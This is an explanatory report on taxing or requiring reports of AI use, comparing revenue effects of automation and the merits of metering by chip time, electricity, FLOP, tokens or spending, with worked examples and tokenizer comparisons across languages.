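# Taxing and reporting AI use by compute, tokens or inference spending

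## Why payroll matters and what it would mean to meter AI use

A tax on AI use is a charge on running AI systems, separate from any tax on the profits of the companies that build them. Proposals differ on whether to measure the computation a system performs, the fragments of text it processes, or the money its users spend on it. A government could also collect these figures without charging a tax. Interest in both taxing and reporting AI use has grown because rich countries rely heavily on taxes that employers withhold from wages, and AI has begun to do work that employees used to do.

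If an American insurer employs 100 claims analysts at $100,000 a year each, the insurer and the analysts together pay 15.3 percent of those wages, or $1.53 million, in Social Security and Medicare taxes. If every analyst is single and takes the standard deduction, their federal income tax for 2026 adds about $1.32 million. If the insurer then replaces all of them with AI services that cost $3 million a year, the government loses that $2.85 million in tax. After paying for the AI services, the insurer saves about $7.8 million in wages and its half of the payroll taxes. If it keeps that saving as profit, it pays corporate income tax of 21 percent on it, or $1.63 million. The Treasury is still $1.2 million short, and the gap widens if competition forces the insurer to pass the saving on to its customers.

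The government also loses information. American employers report wages and withheld taxes to the Internal Revenue Service every quarter, and each year they file a W-2 form for each employee with the person's name, Social Security number and pay. British employers report on or before every payday. These filings show who works at the insurer, what each person earns and, over time, who has left. After the switch, the insurer records a purchase of services from a supplier, and nobody reports to the tax authority what those services do. Real cases are larger. Transformer's *Why we need to think about taxing AI* opens with the business-software company Salesforce, which cut 4,000 customer support roles in 2025 because of productivity gains from AI agents.

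### From the chip to the claims desk

The insurer buys inference, which is the running of a trained AI model to produce output. Training is the earlier stage that sets the model's parameters. A claim file enters a language model as a string of tokens, each a word or part of a word, and the model generates its answer one token at a time. Many models first produce reasoning tokens, which work through the problem before the answer and which the customer often never sees. The amount of arithmetic all this takes is the task's compute. Engineers measure it in floating-point operations (FLOP) or, more roughly, in hours of chip time. Suppliers usually charge by the million tokens, so an ordinary invoice already includes an approximate measure of use.

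Several companies may be involved when an insurer uses AI to handle claims. A compute provider rents out chips, which it may or may not own. A model provider runs a model on the rented chips and sells access to it. The deployer, here the insurer, uses the model in its own operations. *Position* (Irwin, Wu and Barez, 2026), a conference paper from Oxford that argues for taxes on tokens, distinguishes the compute provider from the model provider so that the first can check the second's token count. One company can fill several of these roles, as Google does when it sells access to its own Gemini models from its own data centers. A deployer can also self-host, which means downloading an open-weight model, whose parameters anyone may copy, and running it on hardware it owns or rents. Self-hosting leaves no invoice for tokens because no model provider is involved.

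Which company has to report or pay matters as much as which unit is metered. Faivre and Cen (2026) say in *Taxing Artificial Intelligence* that picking the right actor and activity along this chain is critical, but difficult because "AI-ness" is hard to define. A compute provider can see that its chips were busy, for example, but may not know that they were being used to settle insurance claims.

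### Revenue and visibility

A meter on inference could help raise revenue. It could also increase visibility, meaning what an outside authority can learn about an organization without relying on the organization's own account.

Reporting and taxation can each exist without the other. A government could require each provider to file a yearly statement of what every business customer bought, much as banks report the interest they pay to depositors, and levy no tax. Tax lawyers call this third-party reporting, because the information comes from someone other than the taxpayer. A tax on a provider's total sales would raise money without revealing anything about the insurer. Faivre and Cen give three reasons to tax AI: to discourage harmful activity, to redistribute gains and costs, and to pay for oversight. A reporting duty alone would do none of these directly, though it could supply the information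 needed for a later tax.

The two purposes also depend on different facts. A new source of revenue is urgent only if labor tax revenue falls across the economy, which is disputed. The insurer's work becomes less visible as soon as its analysts leave the payroll, even if they all find better jobs the next week.

### How much revenue rests on labor

Estimates of labor's share of US federal revenue range from two-thirds to 84 percent, and much of the difference comes from how that share is defined. *Federal Revenue When AI Replaces Labor* (Price and Suresh 2026), a report from the research organization RAND, reaches 84 percent for 2024 by adding all individual income tax to payroll taxes, although investors and business owners pay part of that income tax. The economists Korinek and Lockwood exclude that part in *The future of tax policy* (2026). They estimate that payroll taxes provide about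 36 percent of federal revenue and individual income tax about 49 percent, and they attribute a fifth of the income tax to business and investment income. That leaves roughly 75 percent, which still includes tax on retirement income. Another RAND publication, *If AI Takes the Jobs, Who Will Pay the Taxes?* (Wenger 2026), gives about two-thirds.

In the United Kingdom, income tax and national insurance (the British payroll tax) made up 42 percent of government tax revenue in 2024/25, according to Transformer. The British percentage is lower than the American ones partly because Britain has a large value-added tax. The figures are also not fully comparable, because the American percentages leave out state and local governments, which rely more on sales and property taxes.

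In *Public Finance in the Age of AI* (2026), Korinek and Lockwood also work out how much labor taxes could ever raise. They model output as Y = A·K^a·L^(1−a), where K is capital, L is labor, A is productivity and a is capital's share of income. Workers receive a share of 1 − a, so a tax on wages at rate t raises (1 − a)·t·Y.

A higher rate also shrinks Y, because people work less when they keep less of their pay. With the capital stock and any consumption tax held fixed, labor supply is proportional to (1 − t)^e. Here e is the elasticity of labor supply: roughly, the percentage by which work falls when the share of wages that workers keep falls by one percent. Output is then proportional to (1 − t)^(e(1−a)), and revenue to t·(1 − t)^(e(1−a)). Revenue peaks at a tax rate of 1/(1 + e(1 − a)), where it comes to this share of GDP:

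maximum labor tax revenue / GDP = (1 − a) / (1 + e(1 − a))

Irwin and colleagues reuse the formula and describe e as governing the taxable labor base, but in the original e governs the supply of labor. The base's response is smaller, e(1 − a) rather than e, because wages rise as labor becomes scarcer.

With e at 0.5 and capital receiving 40 percent of income, close to the present American split, the ceiling on labor tax revenue is 0.6/1.3, or about 46 percent of GDP. If capital receives 80 percent, the ceiling falls to 0.2/1.1, or about 18 percent. Korinek and Lockwood put all US taxes together at around 25 percent of GDP. The first ceiling is far above that, but under the second, no tax rate on labor could raise enough to fund today's government. The ceiling equals current tax revenue when labor's share of income drops to about 29 percent.

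The ceiling is of little use as a forecast because it assumes wage taxes of 77 percent in the first case and 91 percent in the second. At ordinary rates, revenue as a share of GDP would come under pressure sooner and would fall in proportion to labor's share. A 30 percent tax on all wages raises 18 percent of GDP when workers receive 60 percent of GDP, and 6 percent when they receive 20 percent. But AI powerful enough to move capital's share that far would probably also make GDP much larger. Korinek and Lockwood acknowledge in a footnote that labor earnings could even rise in absolute terms. In the worked example, the maximum revenue in dollars would be unchanged after the shift if the economy had grown to about two and a half times its size.

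### Whether the tax base will erode

Price and Suresh simulated federal revenue in four scenarios, which differ in whether displaced workers find new jobs and whether the owners of AI charge monopoly prices or competition pushes the price down to about the cost of running it. They examined a hypothetical case in which AI replaces all human labor and a transitional one in which it displaces 10 percent of the workforce.

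In the insurer's case, a provider with monopoly pricing charges almost as much for the AI as the analysts used to cost, and keeps the $7.8 million as profit. If the provider charges at cost, policyholders get the saving through lower premiums. Before the switch, the 100 jobs brought in $2.9 million a year.

| Federal tax per year after the switch | Analysts find equal pay elsewhere | Analysts find no work |
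|---|---|---|
| Monopoly price for AI | $4.5 million | $1.6 million |
| AI at cost, saving passed on | $2.9 million | nothing |

This is a simple calculation at current tax rates, and it leaves out the months without pay and the fall in household spending. RAND's results are gloomier, with Price and Suresh expecting a fiscal shock equivalent to a recession even if displaced workers find positions with similar compensation. In the monopoly scenarios, most of the lost wages turn into profit, but corporate tax rates would have to roughly double to match the rates on labor. The gap is widest for high earners. The top federal rate is 37 percent on labor income, compared with 21 percent on corporate income and 23.8 percent on long-term capital gains, according to Axios' *Don't count on AI to fix America's deficit problem* (2026). Cheap AI could reduce tax receipts further because, as firms lose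 their margins and prices fall, revenue can shrink in dollars even while real output holds steady.

Wenger's brief, published in November 2026, projects that AI will displace 10 to 15 percent of the hours Americans work over the next 15 years, with lawyers, analysts, software developers and financial professionals affected most. That is close to RAND's transitional case and far from its total one.

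The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a Washington think tank, had already argued in May that the worry was overstated. ITIF's *AI Is Not Going to Reduce Labor's Share of Income* models federal revenue from a starting point of $4.7 trillion and a labor share of 57 percent, with GDP growing at its average rate for 2004 to 2024. For revenue to drop below its starting level, labor's share would have to fall to about 52 percent within one year, or to 21 percent by the tenth year. The share mostly stayed between 57 and 64 percent from the 1950s to 2023. ITIF expects displaced workers to move into new occupations, as they did after earlier waves of machinery and computers.

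The test is lenient. The model's growth rate of a little over 4 percent a year includes inflation, so the same dollar revenue would buy about 18 percent less after ten years if prices rise 2 percent a year. The model also taxes labor income at only 17 percent, which implies that labor supplies about 57 percent of federal revenue. If the share is instead 75 percent, as Korinek and Lockwood count it, the threshold in year ten rises from 21 percent to about 30 percent. But ITIF counts no extra tax revenue from the profits that replace wages, which makes the tax base look more fragile than it is. Even a fall to 30 percent would be far outside the postwar record.

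Economists who model AI as a boost to growth mostly find that it helps the budget, though less than earlier booms did. *How Potential AI Futures Would Play Out in the Current Tax System* (Iselin and Nunn, 2026), from the Budget Lab at Yale, projects that rapid AI growth would raise federal revenue by up to $216 billion, or 3.3 percent, by 2030. The shift of income from labor to capital limits that gain. *Can AI restore fiscal sustainability in the US?* (Harris, Mehrotra and Overcash, 2026), from Brookings, estimates that a productivity surge could cut deficits by about 5 percentage points of GDP by 2036, but that offsetting forces, including the same shift, could cancel more than half of that. *How Might Fiscal Policy Respond to the Rise of Artificial Intelligence?* (Dynan, Elmendorf and Sheiner, 2026) models four scenarios that combine faster productivity growth, inequality, job displacement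 and a higher capital share in different ways. All four lower the national debt, by 39 to 49 percent of GDP over 30 years, according to an interview about the paper, Harvard Griffin GSAS's *How AI Might Impact Economy and What Government Could Do About It*.

These results conflict less than they seem to. A dollar of profit generally yields less tax than a dollar of pay, so a falling labor share lowers revenue per dollar of output, but fast enough growth more than makes up for this. Total revenue is at serious risk if people stay out of work and competition leaves few profits to tax, as in the bottom right corner of the table. No one has shown that this outcome is likely. Raising the corporate tax rate would help least in that case, but there would still be AI use to tax.

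### From robot taxes to token taxes

Proposals to tax machine labor predate language models. Bill Gates popularized the robot tax in a 2017 interview with Quartz. Around the same time, Xavier Oberson, a professor of tax law in Geneva, proposed taxing firms on an imputed salary for each robot, roughly what the replaced worker would have earned. He took the idea from Switzerland's tax on the rent that homeowners notionally pay themselves. Irwin and colleagues review other proposals, which would tax layoffs caused by automation or stop firms from deducting the cost of the machines. The common aim was neutrality, since taxing a worker but not the machine that does the same job gives firms a financial incentive to automate.

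The main obstacle to a robot tax was defining what to tax. Spencer Bastani, an economist at a Swedish labor-market institute, told Transformer that it is hard to say whether a given robot replaces labor or merely improves capital. South Korea's much-cited "robot tax" concerned tax credits for investment in automation and did not involve counting robots.

AI services avoid part of the problem because, although a chatbot can't be counted as a physical machine, its provider bills for a stated quantity of use. By 2025 Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, had suggested a possible tax on tokens sold to end users. In a 2026 policy paper, OpenAI called for taxes on automated labor and warned that payroll tax revenue would decline, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Calls for AI Taxes to Protect Safety Nets*. Korinek and Lockwood sort the newer proposals by what they tax. A compute tax applies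 to hardware and computing resources, which makes it a tax on capital. A token tax applies to output, and it works like a sales tax if only final consumers pay it.

Proposals to tax tokens instead of robots replaced a hypothetical salary with an actual transaction, which is far easier to tax. But the tax no longer depends on whether a job was lost, since a token count is the same whether the model took over an analyst's work or helped the analyst do it. Korinek and Lockwood, as well as Irwin and colleagues, would also exempt business purchases from a token tax to avoid discouraging investment, so the insurer would owe nothing on the services that replaced its 100 analysts. A reporting duty could still cover those purchases.

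## What can be counted: chips, electricity, computation, tokens or spending

A government could measure AI use in five ways: by the time chips spend on a task, the electricity they draw, the computation they perform, the tokens a model takes in and produces, or the money the customer pays. Different companies hold these records, and one measure can rise while another falls even if the work stays the same.

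Suppose the insurer uses a model to review a 50-page contract and write a 1,500-word memo on its risks. At 450 words a page, the contract has 22,500 words. A token is usually taken to be three-quarters of an English word, so the model reads about 30,000 tokens and writes about 2,000. Companies rarely publish the size of their leading models, so the physical quantities below assume an open-weight model with 70 billion parameters. They also assume chips that draw 700 watts and sustain 400 trillion operations a second, roughly the figures for Nvidia's H100.

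### Chip time

Compute providers already record chip time because they rent out chips by the hour. Irwin and colleagues note that large cloud companies also log whether a job is training or inference.

The model reads the contract in about 10 seconds of one chip's time because it can process many tokens in parallel. It then writes the memo one token at a time, and the chip has to fetch the model's parameters from memory again for each new token. *LLM Inference Should Be Evaluated as Energy-to-Token Production* (2026) reports a measured figure of about 3.5 joules per token for models of roughly this size, which is 5 milliseconds at 700 watts. The memo's 2,000 tokens therefore take another 10 seconds, and writing a token takes about 14 times as much chip time as reading one.

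The total of 20 seconds is a share of time on chips that serve many customers at once. It is smaller when the server is busier. A newer chip would finish the same review sooner, so a tax on hours would need a different rate for each type of chip. Faivre and Cen suggest that a percentage tax on the price of server time may be more natural than a fixed sum per hour, because compute varies in value.

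### Electricity

Utilities already meter and bill for the electricity entering a data center, so the record comes from a company with no stake in the AI business. Faivre and Cen write that Virginia lawmakers have approved what appears to be the first US tax tied directly to data center electricity use. They consider it much harder to separate AI from a data center's other work.

Twenty seconds at 700 watts is about 4 watt-hours for the chips alone. In Google's data centers, total serving energy is about 1.7 times what the active chips use. At that ratio, the review would use nearly 7 watt-hours at the building's meter. At 20 cents per kilowatt-hour, that electricity costs about a seventh of a cent.

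Yang and Armour (2026), in *Measuring the Inference Energy Efficiency of Open-Weight LLMs*, ran 86 models on hardware ranging from a consumer graphics card to an eight-chip server. Storing a model's parameters in 8 bits instead of 16 cut energy use by about a quarter with no measurable loss of quality. Hardware made a larger difference, with the same models using between about half and 2.2 times as much energy on other machines as on one Nvidia workstation card. The machine that used the least energy was a small desktop computer, but it took much longer to finish, so moving work to it would lower measured electricity use and raise chip time.

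A data center's electricity use is also hard to divide among its customers. *Characterization of Request and Token Energy Costs for LLM Inference Workloads* (2026) explains that providers count tokens, but the hardware uses energy in blocks that several requests share. Part of that energy is fixed, and there is no single correct way to split it. A utility meter could support a tax on the data center, but it doesn't measure how much electricity was used for a single customer, such as an insurer.

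### Computation

Engineers estimate the arithmetic from the size of the model. Each parameter contributes about one multiplication and one addition per token, so a model with N parameters needs about 2N FLOP per token. For the contract:

2 × 70 billion parameters × 32,000 tokens ≈ 4.5 quadrillion FLOP

The rule leaves out the computation that relates each token to all the earlier ones, which grows with the length of the document. Many newer models use only some of their parameters for each token, and for those models N is the number of parameters used per token.

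No one bills for computation by the floating-point operation (FLOP). A provider can calculate the number of FLOP from its token log and the size of its model, but an outsider would need access to both. Governments have set FLOP thresholds in rules for training large models, including the EU's AI Act. A training run has a single total, but measuring inference would require a running sum over every request to every model.

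A provider could, in principle, produce the same output with far fewer FLOP by using a large model only for the tokens that need one. *What Does a Token Cost?* (2026) looked for the smallest model in a family that could reproduce each token of a larger model's answers to math and coding questions. A Qwen model with half a billion parameters reproduced 92 to 95 percent of the tokens. The most demanding tenth of tokens accounted for 64 to 80 percent of the estimated computation in the Qwen family.

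### Tokens

A provider's software counts tokens as they enter and leave the model. *The Token-Energy Law of LLM Decode* (2026) cites Google's figure of over 3.2 quadrillion tokens a month in May 2026, up from about 480 trillion a year earlier. Customers can also keep their own logs. The software company JetBrains routes its engineers' requests to coding agents through an internal gateway, which records the time, model and number of tokens for each request. Agarwal, Lvova and colleagues (2026) used this log in *The AI Era's Lines of Code?* and found that it does not record what the requests were for.

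Invoices are a less dependable record of use than logs. When a customer buys Claude models through Amazon's or Microsoft's marketplace, Anthropic converts the tokens into "consumption units" worth one cent each, and the cloud bill shows a single line, according to Anthropic's *Pricing* page. A reporting rule would therefore have to apply to the provider's log.

#### How a tokenizer splits text

A tokenizer is a program that cuts text into tokens, the pieces a model can process. Developers build it before they train the model. A common method, byte-pair encoding, starts with single characters or bytes, finds the two that occur side by side most often in a large sample of text, and merges them into a new token. It repeats this step until the vocabulary reaches a chosen size, often more than 100,000 tokens. Common words usually become one token, while rare words break into several.

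Developers choose different text samples, vocabulary sizes and splitting rules, so their tokenizers count the same text differently. Roberts, Han and Albanie (2026) found in *How Long Is a Piece of String?* that "antidisestablishmentarianism" takes from four to nine tokens. On longer passages, counts from ten tokenizers differed by roughly 20 to 50 percent for most kinds of text, and by 100 percent for emojis and strings of digits. Essays had about 25 percent more characters per token than technical papers, so 30,000 tokens may be too low for a contract full of defined terms.

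The tokenizer Anthropic introduced with Claude 4.7 produces about 30 percent more tokens for the same text than its predecessor, and Anthropic says it contributes to the models' better performance. Serval (2026), in *The Invisible Language Tax*, ran the same English news articles through seven current tokenizers and got 84,000 tokens from Claude's and 52,000 to 54,000 from the others. In *M-GATE* (2026), a benchmark of multilingual models, recent Claude models also produce more tokens for the same text, with 3.1 characters per token compared with about 4.2 to 4.8 for other models.

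*Tokenization Multiplicity Leads to Arbitrary Price Variation in LLM-as-a-service* (2025) found that a single model often generates the same answer from different sequences of tokens, especially in languages other than English, so two customers can pay different amounts for the same text.

#### Gaps between languages

Tokenizers are trained mostly on English, and they usually split text in other languages into more tokens. Serval compared professional translations of the same articles. The figures show how many tokens each language uses for every English token.

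| Language | OpenAI | Qwen3 | DeepSeek | Gemma 3 | Mistral |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| French | 1.36 | 1.56 | 1.55 | 1.41 | 1.31 |
| Chinese (simplified) | 1.26 | 1.03 | 0.95 | 1.09 | 1.40 |
| Hindi | 1.61 | 4.56 | 2.90 | 1.34 | 1.84 |
| Khmer | 3.24 | 6.27 | 6.46 | 2.43 | 14.32 |

A flat tax per token would charge a Cambodian firm between 2.4 and 14 times as much as an English-speaking competitor for the same content. Script can matter more than language. In *The Indic Token Tax in 2026* (2026), Hindi took 4.78 times as many tokens as English with GPT-4's tokenizer, but Hinglish, a mixture of Hindi and English, took only 1.36 times as many.

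Irwin and colleagues accept that tokens are not a standard unit and propose separate rates for different languages and model families. They worry less about the tokenizer, because a tax would encourage providers to make it more efficient and save energy. They are partly right, since a model does less work when it has fewer tokens to process. But providers would then control part of the tax base, because they write their own tokenizers and can reduce the token count without changing the activity. Wossnig (2026), in *Simulating a Post-Automation Economy*, attributes this objection to the commentator Dave Friedman.

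Serval's prototype tokenizer, which has the same vocabulary size as Mistral's, used 11.5 percent fewer tokens for French but 30 to 38 percent more for Spanish and German. A French provider could reduce its domestic tax base by adopting such a tokenizer, though not immediately, because a new tokenizer requires at least partial retraining of the model.

Douglas Holtz-Eakin, president of the American Action Forum, made a broader complaint in Bloomberg Government's *Nations Are Angling for Ways to Tax AI. Defining How Is Elusive* (2026): "It's hard to figure out what one token is." Each tokenizer defines a token exactly, but there is no common definition. A law could supply one by naming a public tokenizer that every provider must use for tax counts. Providers would then have to run all their customers' text, including hidden reasoning, through a second counter. The same content would still be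 taxed differently in different languages. Charging by the character wouldn't fix this either, because the French translations in Serval's sample are 18 percent longer than the English originals.

### Spending

The contract review costs 16 cents at the autumn 2026 list price of GPT-5.6 Sol ($4 per million input tokens and $20 per million output tokens). The buyer and seller both record this sum in their ordinary accounts, which tax authorities already know how to audit.

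The price of tokens depends heavily on which model the customer chooses. On OpenAI's *Pricing* page, the same 32,000 tokens cost less than a cent with GPT-5.6 Luna and $1.26 with GPT-5.5 Pro, 150 times as much. For GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI also charges half price for work that can wait and double for fast service. Large customers negotiate discounts, and a software company may include AI in a subscription without stating a separate price. Token prices have also fallen quickly, which complicates the choice of a tax rate.

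Token counts and prices per token can both vary widely between providers. *The African Language Tax* (2026) estimated the annual cost of running a busy chat service in various African languages. For languages written in the Ethiopic script, a better tokenizer cut the cost by a factor of three, and a lower price per token cut it by a further factor of 6.4.

Still, spending indicates value to the buyer in a way the other units don't. The insurer wouldn't pay 16 cents for a review it expected to be worth less, so the price is a rough minimum for that value. It gives little indication of how much more the review may be worth.

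### Changing one thing at a time

The table shows how each of five changes affects the contract's readings. In every case the insurer gets one review of the same contract.

| Change | Chip time | Electricity (chips only) | FLOP (quadrillions) | Tokens | Price |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 20 s | 4.0 Wh | 4.5 | 32,000 | $0.16 |
| Model needs half the FLOP per token | 10 s | 2.0 Wh | 2.2 | 32,000 | $0.16 |
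| Tokenizer produces 62% more tokens | 33 s | 6.5 Wh | 7.3 | 52,000 | $0.26 |
| Contract and memo are in French | 28 s | 5.4 Wh | 6.1 | 44,000 | $0.22 |
| Agent rereads the contract from a cache over 20 steps | 20 s | 4.0 Wh | 4.5 | 602,000 | $0.42 |
| Model adds 10,000 reasoning tokens | 70 s | 13.7 Wh | 5.9 | 42,000 | $0.36 |

A more efficient model reduces the chips, electricity and computation needed to produce the same number of tokens. The price stays the same unless the provider passes on the saving.

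The tokenizer row uses Serval's measurement of the gap between OpenAI's tokenizer and Claude's. Claude Opus 5.5 had the same list price per token as GPT-5.6 Sol, but the same text cost about 62 percent more with Claude because it was split into more tokens. If the two models were equally large, the physical readings would also rise, because the model runs once for every token. French has a similar but smaller effect.

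An AI agent works in steps, and at each step its software typically sends the model the whole conversation again, including the contract. A provider can cache the intermediate calculations from the first time the model reads the contract and reuse them. Over 20 steps, the model then receives the contract 20 times but processes it only once, so the token count rises nineteenfold while the physical measurements barely change. Without a cache, FLOP would also rise nineteenfold.

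Software commonly resends large amounts of the same text to a model with each request. At JetBrains, the median request sent about 400 times as many tokens as came back. Providers charge less for repeated tokens read from a cache, at a tenth of the normal input price for GPT-5.6 Sol and a fortieth for Claude Fable 5.1. A token tax that counted cached tokens in full would mostly measure how often software resends the same text. If the law excluded them, the tax authority would have to rely on the provider's record of which tokens came from the cache.

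Reasoning tokens have the opposite effect. In the example, they raise the token count and FLOP by only 31 percent but more than triple chip time and electricity, because a model writes tokens much more slowly than it reads them. Yang and Armour similarly found that switching on reasoning multiplied energy use by about 3.7 on average. Providers normally charge for reasoning tokens as output, so the price in the example more than doubles. Customers can often choose how much reasoning to buy. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* page, for instance, lists five levels of reasoning effort.

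### Do tokens track work better than FLOP?

Irwin, Wu and Barez argue that a token tax tracks the value of displaced work more steadily than a FLOP tax. In their example, a model needs F operations to write 1,000 tokens of website code, and the provider then improves it to need only F/2. The code is worth as much as before, but a FLOP tax now raises half the revenue, while a token tax raises the same amount.

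They are right about that case, which is the second row of the table. But the FLOP a task needs is the product of two quantities:

FLOP per task = tokens per task × FLOP per token

The example changes only FLOP per token. If a better model solves the task in half the tokens at the same FLOP per token, both taxes fall by half. If a larger model needs half the tokens but twice the FLOP per token, the token tax halves and the FLOP tax stays the same, the reverse of the example. If the model writes 5,000 reasoning tokens before the 1,000 tokens of code, the token tax is six times as high for the same website.

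The number of tokens used per task varies widely, both between models and between attempts by the same model. In *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?*, Bai, Huang and colleagues (2026) gave eight models the same 500 programming problems, four times each. Kimi-K2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 averaged over 1.5 million more tokens per problem than GPT-5, and the gap persisted on the 230 problems that all eight models solved. The same model's most expensive attempt at a problem typically used about twice as many tokens as its cheapest, and in extreme cases 30 times as many.

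AI systems that use more tokens sometimes produce worse results. In *ARCHER* (2026), which tested how well AI systems turn regulations into executable code, the open-weight model GPT-OSS-120B used 21.8 times as many input tokens as GPT-5.5 in one setup and was barely half as accurate. Switching to GPT-5.5 in that setup would cut a per-token tax bill by more than 90 percent and improve the result. *The Reasoning Tax* (2026) reports that reasoning models may generate orders of magnitude more tokens than ordinary models on the same benchmark. In Yang and Armour's tests, reasoning raised the median score by 4.5 points, but 8 of 44 configurations did worse, partly because they ran out of tokens before finishing.

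The software around the model also affects the count. *What Does a Harness Buy?* (2026) compared several such programs on identical tasks. For some models, the most expensive program cost less than 10 percent more than the cheapest, but for one model it cost three to four times as much.

The time a problem would take a person is also a poor guide to how many tokens it will use. Bai and colleagues compared token use with experts' estimates of how long each problem would take a programmer. Problems with longer estimates used more tokens on average, but the correlation was modest (0.32, where 1 is perfect agreement). About 7 percent of the problems rated at under 15 minutes used more tokens than the average problem rated at over an hour.

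Token use also tracked output only loosely in a real workplace. Agarwal and colleagues followed 404 JetBrains engineers for five weeks and grouped their weeks by the number of code changes they submitted. Within each group, heavy users consumed 39 to 240 times as many tokens as light users. When an engineer doubled their token use from one week to another, they submitted only about 10 percent more changes. Some of the extra tokens probably went into useful work that produces no code, since technical staff said in a survey that they also used agents for research, analysis and planning.

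Nearly all of this evidence comes from programming, where agents can loop and retry for a long time. Token counts should be steadier for a task like reading a contract once and writing a memo. Still, the argument for tokens over FLOP is narrower than Irwin and colleagues suggest. Tokens are the better unit when hardware or software makes each token cheaper to produce, but they lose that advantage when models change how many tokens they need per task. Irwin and colleagues are open to combining the two taxes, but a combined tax would still rise and fall with tokens per task.

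Spending comes closest to a usable compromise, mainly because the buyer and seller both record it and it reflects what the buyer was willing to pay. Electricity use is the hardest measure to falsify but the least closely tied to any particular customer's work.

| Unit | Ease of measurement | Ease of manipulation | Closeness to work done |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip time | Easy for rented chips; difficult to divide among customers who share them | Moderate: faster chips and fuller servers lower it | Weak |
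| Electricity | Very easy for a data center; difficult for one customer | Low for the meter itself; efficient hardware lowers the reading | Very weak |
| FLOP | Difficult: requires the model's size and the token log | Moderate: smaller models and better software lower it | Weak; falls as models become more efficient |
| Tokens | Easy for the provider; no common definition | High: depends on the tokenizer, caching and reasoning effort | Weak to moderate; steady only if tokens per task stay the same |
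| Spending | Easy: buyer and seller both keep invoices | Moderate between independent companies; high where a group sets its own prices | Moderate; a floor under the value to the buyer |

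## Who would pay, and how the bill is worked out

A law that taxes AI use must specify who files the return and how to calculate the tax. A government could collect the tax at any of several sales between the chipmaker and the final user, such as an insurer that uses AI to process claims. It could charge a per-unit tax, such as 50 cents per million tokens, or a percentage tax on the price.

### Where to collect

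*34 Ways to Tax AI* (Ramzanali, 2026) groups local, state and federal options by who would pay. Data center owners and operators would pay ten of the 34 taxes, AI companies and their business customers another ten, and employers that automate four.

A government could start by taxing whoever buys or owns the chips, which would require no record of what the chips do. But the owner of an idle chip would pay as much as the owner of a busy one, so this would tax investment in hardware more than AI use.

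A compute provider's rental income follows AI use more closely, but it includes training as well as inference, and a large cloud company also earns money from hosting websites and databases. In August 2026 Senator Ron Wyden, an Oregon Democrat, proposed a tax on the gross receipts of US data center operators, meaning their sales before any costs. According to the Tax Foundation, a Washington research group, the proposal does not set a rate. It exempts small data centers, corporate IT departments and "internet infrastructure". It also exempts data centers that predate 2024, except those of the largest companies.

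Taxes on gross receipts add up when a government collects them at more than one stage. Suppose compute providers and model providers both owe 3 percent, and the insurer's model provider spends half of its $3 million in sales on rented chips. The model provider owes $90,000 and the compute provider owes another $45,000. A competitor with the same sales that runs its models in its own data centers owes only the $90,000, because it rents no chips. Wyden's plan partly addresses this with a minimum tax on large data center users.

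The model provider is the first company in the chain that knows both how many tokens the insurer used and how much it paid for them. A few large providers also make most of the sales, so the tax authority would have few returns to check. Most of the proposals below would collect the tax from the provider.

A business that deploys AI knows things its suppliers don't, such as whether it used the tokens to settle claims and how many analysts it let go. A tax on deployers could therefore depend on what the AI was used for. But every business that uses AI would have to file a return describing its own use, and each would have an obvious interest in saying that the AI assisted workers rather than replaced them.

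A tax on final customers would work like an American sales tax, which the seller adds to the bill and sends to the government. It would cover someone who pays for a chatbot at home. It would not cover an insurer's policyholders, who help pay for the insurer's AI through their premiums but don't buy tokens themselves.

The company that files the return doesn't necessarily bear the cost. An AI provider that owes a tax can raise its prices, and an insurer that buys its services can then raise premiums. Irwin and colleagues compare this to tariffs and say economists still need to model the size of the effect.

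### A fixed sum or a share of the price

In May 2026, the American investor Mark Cuban proposed a federal charge of less than 50 cents per million tokens, according to Digital Today. A year earlier, in Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2025), Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei had suggested that perhaps 3 percent of the revenue from model use go to the government. Amodei called this a "token tax", although it would be calculated from revenue rather than the number of tokens.

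The contract review in the earlier example costs 16 cents for 32,000 tokens, or $5 per million. At that price, the insurer's $3 million a year buys 50 billion tokens a month. The table shows the monthly tax on those tokens as the price falls, assuming Cuban's charge is set at its upper limit of 50 cents.

| Price per million tokens | Monthly spending | 50 cents per million | 3% of price | 10% of price |
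|---|---|---|---|---|
| $5.00 | $250,000 | $25,000 | $7,500 | $25,000 |
| $2.00 | $100,000 | $25,000 | $3,000 | $10,000 |
| $0.20 | $10,000 | $25,000 | $300 | $1,000 |

When the price drops from $2 to 20 cents per million tokens, the fixed charge still raises $25,000, while the revenue from the 3 percent tax falls from $3,000 to $300. The fixed charge is now two and a half times the price of the product. In general, a fixed charge of u per million tokens and a percentage tax at rate t raise the same amount when the price per million tokens is u/t. For a 50-cent charge and a 3 percent tax, that price is $16.67. Nearly everything now on sale costs less than that, so Cuban's charge at its limit would be the heavier tax.

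#### How fast prices fall

How large a fixed per-token charge is relative to the price depends on whether one tracks a fixed level of ability or the models that people actually buy. Stanford's AI Index for 2025 tracked a fixed level of ability and found that the price of a model about as good as GPT-3.5, the model behind the original ChatGPT, fell from $20 per million tokens in November 2022 to 7 cents in October 2024. A charge of 50 cents per million tokens would have been 2.5 percent of the price at the start of that period and about seven times the price at the end.

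Prices for leading models have fallen far more slowly, because developers keep replacing them with better ones. In March 2023 OpenAI charged $60 per million input tokens and $120 per million output tokens for the version of GPT-4 that could read a document as long as the contract. The review would have cost $2.04 then and costs 16 cents now with GPT-5.6 Sol, so the price has halved roughly once a year. A 3 percent tax on the review would have fallen from 6 cents to half a cent.

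The worked example also assumes that the number of tokens stays the same, but cheaper tokens lead people to use more. Google's monthly token count grew almost sevenfold in the year to May 2026. If prices halved while use grew that much, a percentage tax would raise more than three times as much as before. If prices fell to a tenth with the same growth in use, it would raise a third less. A per-unit tax would raise almost seven times as much in both cases.

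#### Which customers a fixed charge hits

At 50 cents per million tokens, the tax on one contract review is 1.6 cents whichever model does it. That adds about 1 percent to the cost with the expensive GPT-5.5 Pro and 10 percent with GPT-5.6 Sol, but nearly triples it with the cheap GPT-5.6 Luna. If an agent rereads the contract over 20 steps and cached tokens are taxed in full, the tax is 30 cents on a job that costs 42 cents.

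David Friedman, a critic of Cuban's plan, pointed out that a million tokens might produce either spam or valuable legal analysis, according to The AI Daily Brief. A percentage tax at least rises with what the customer pays.

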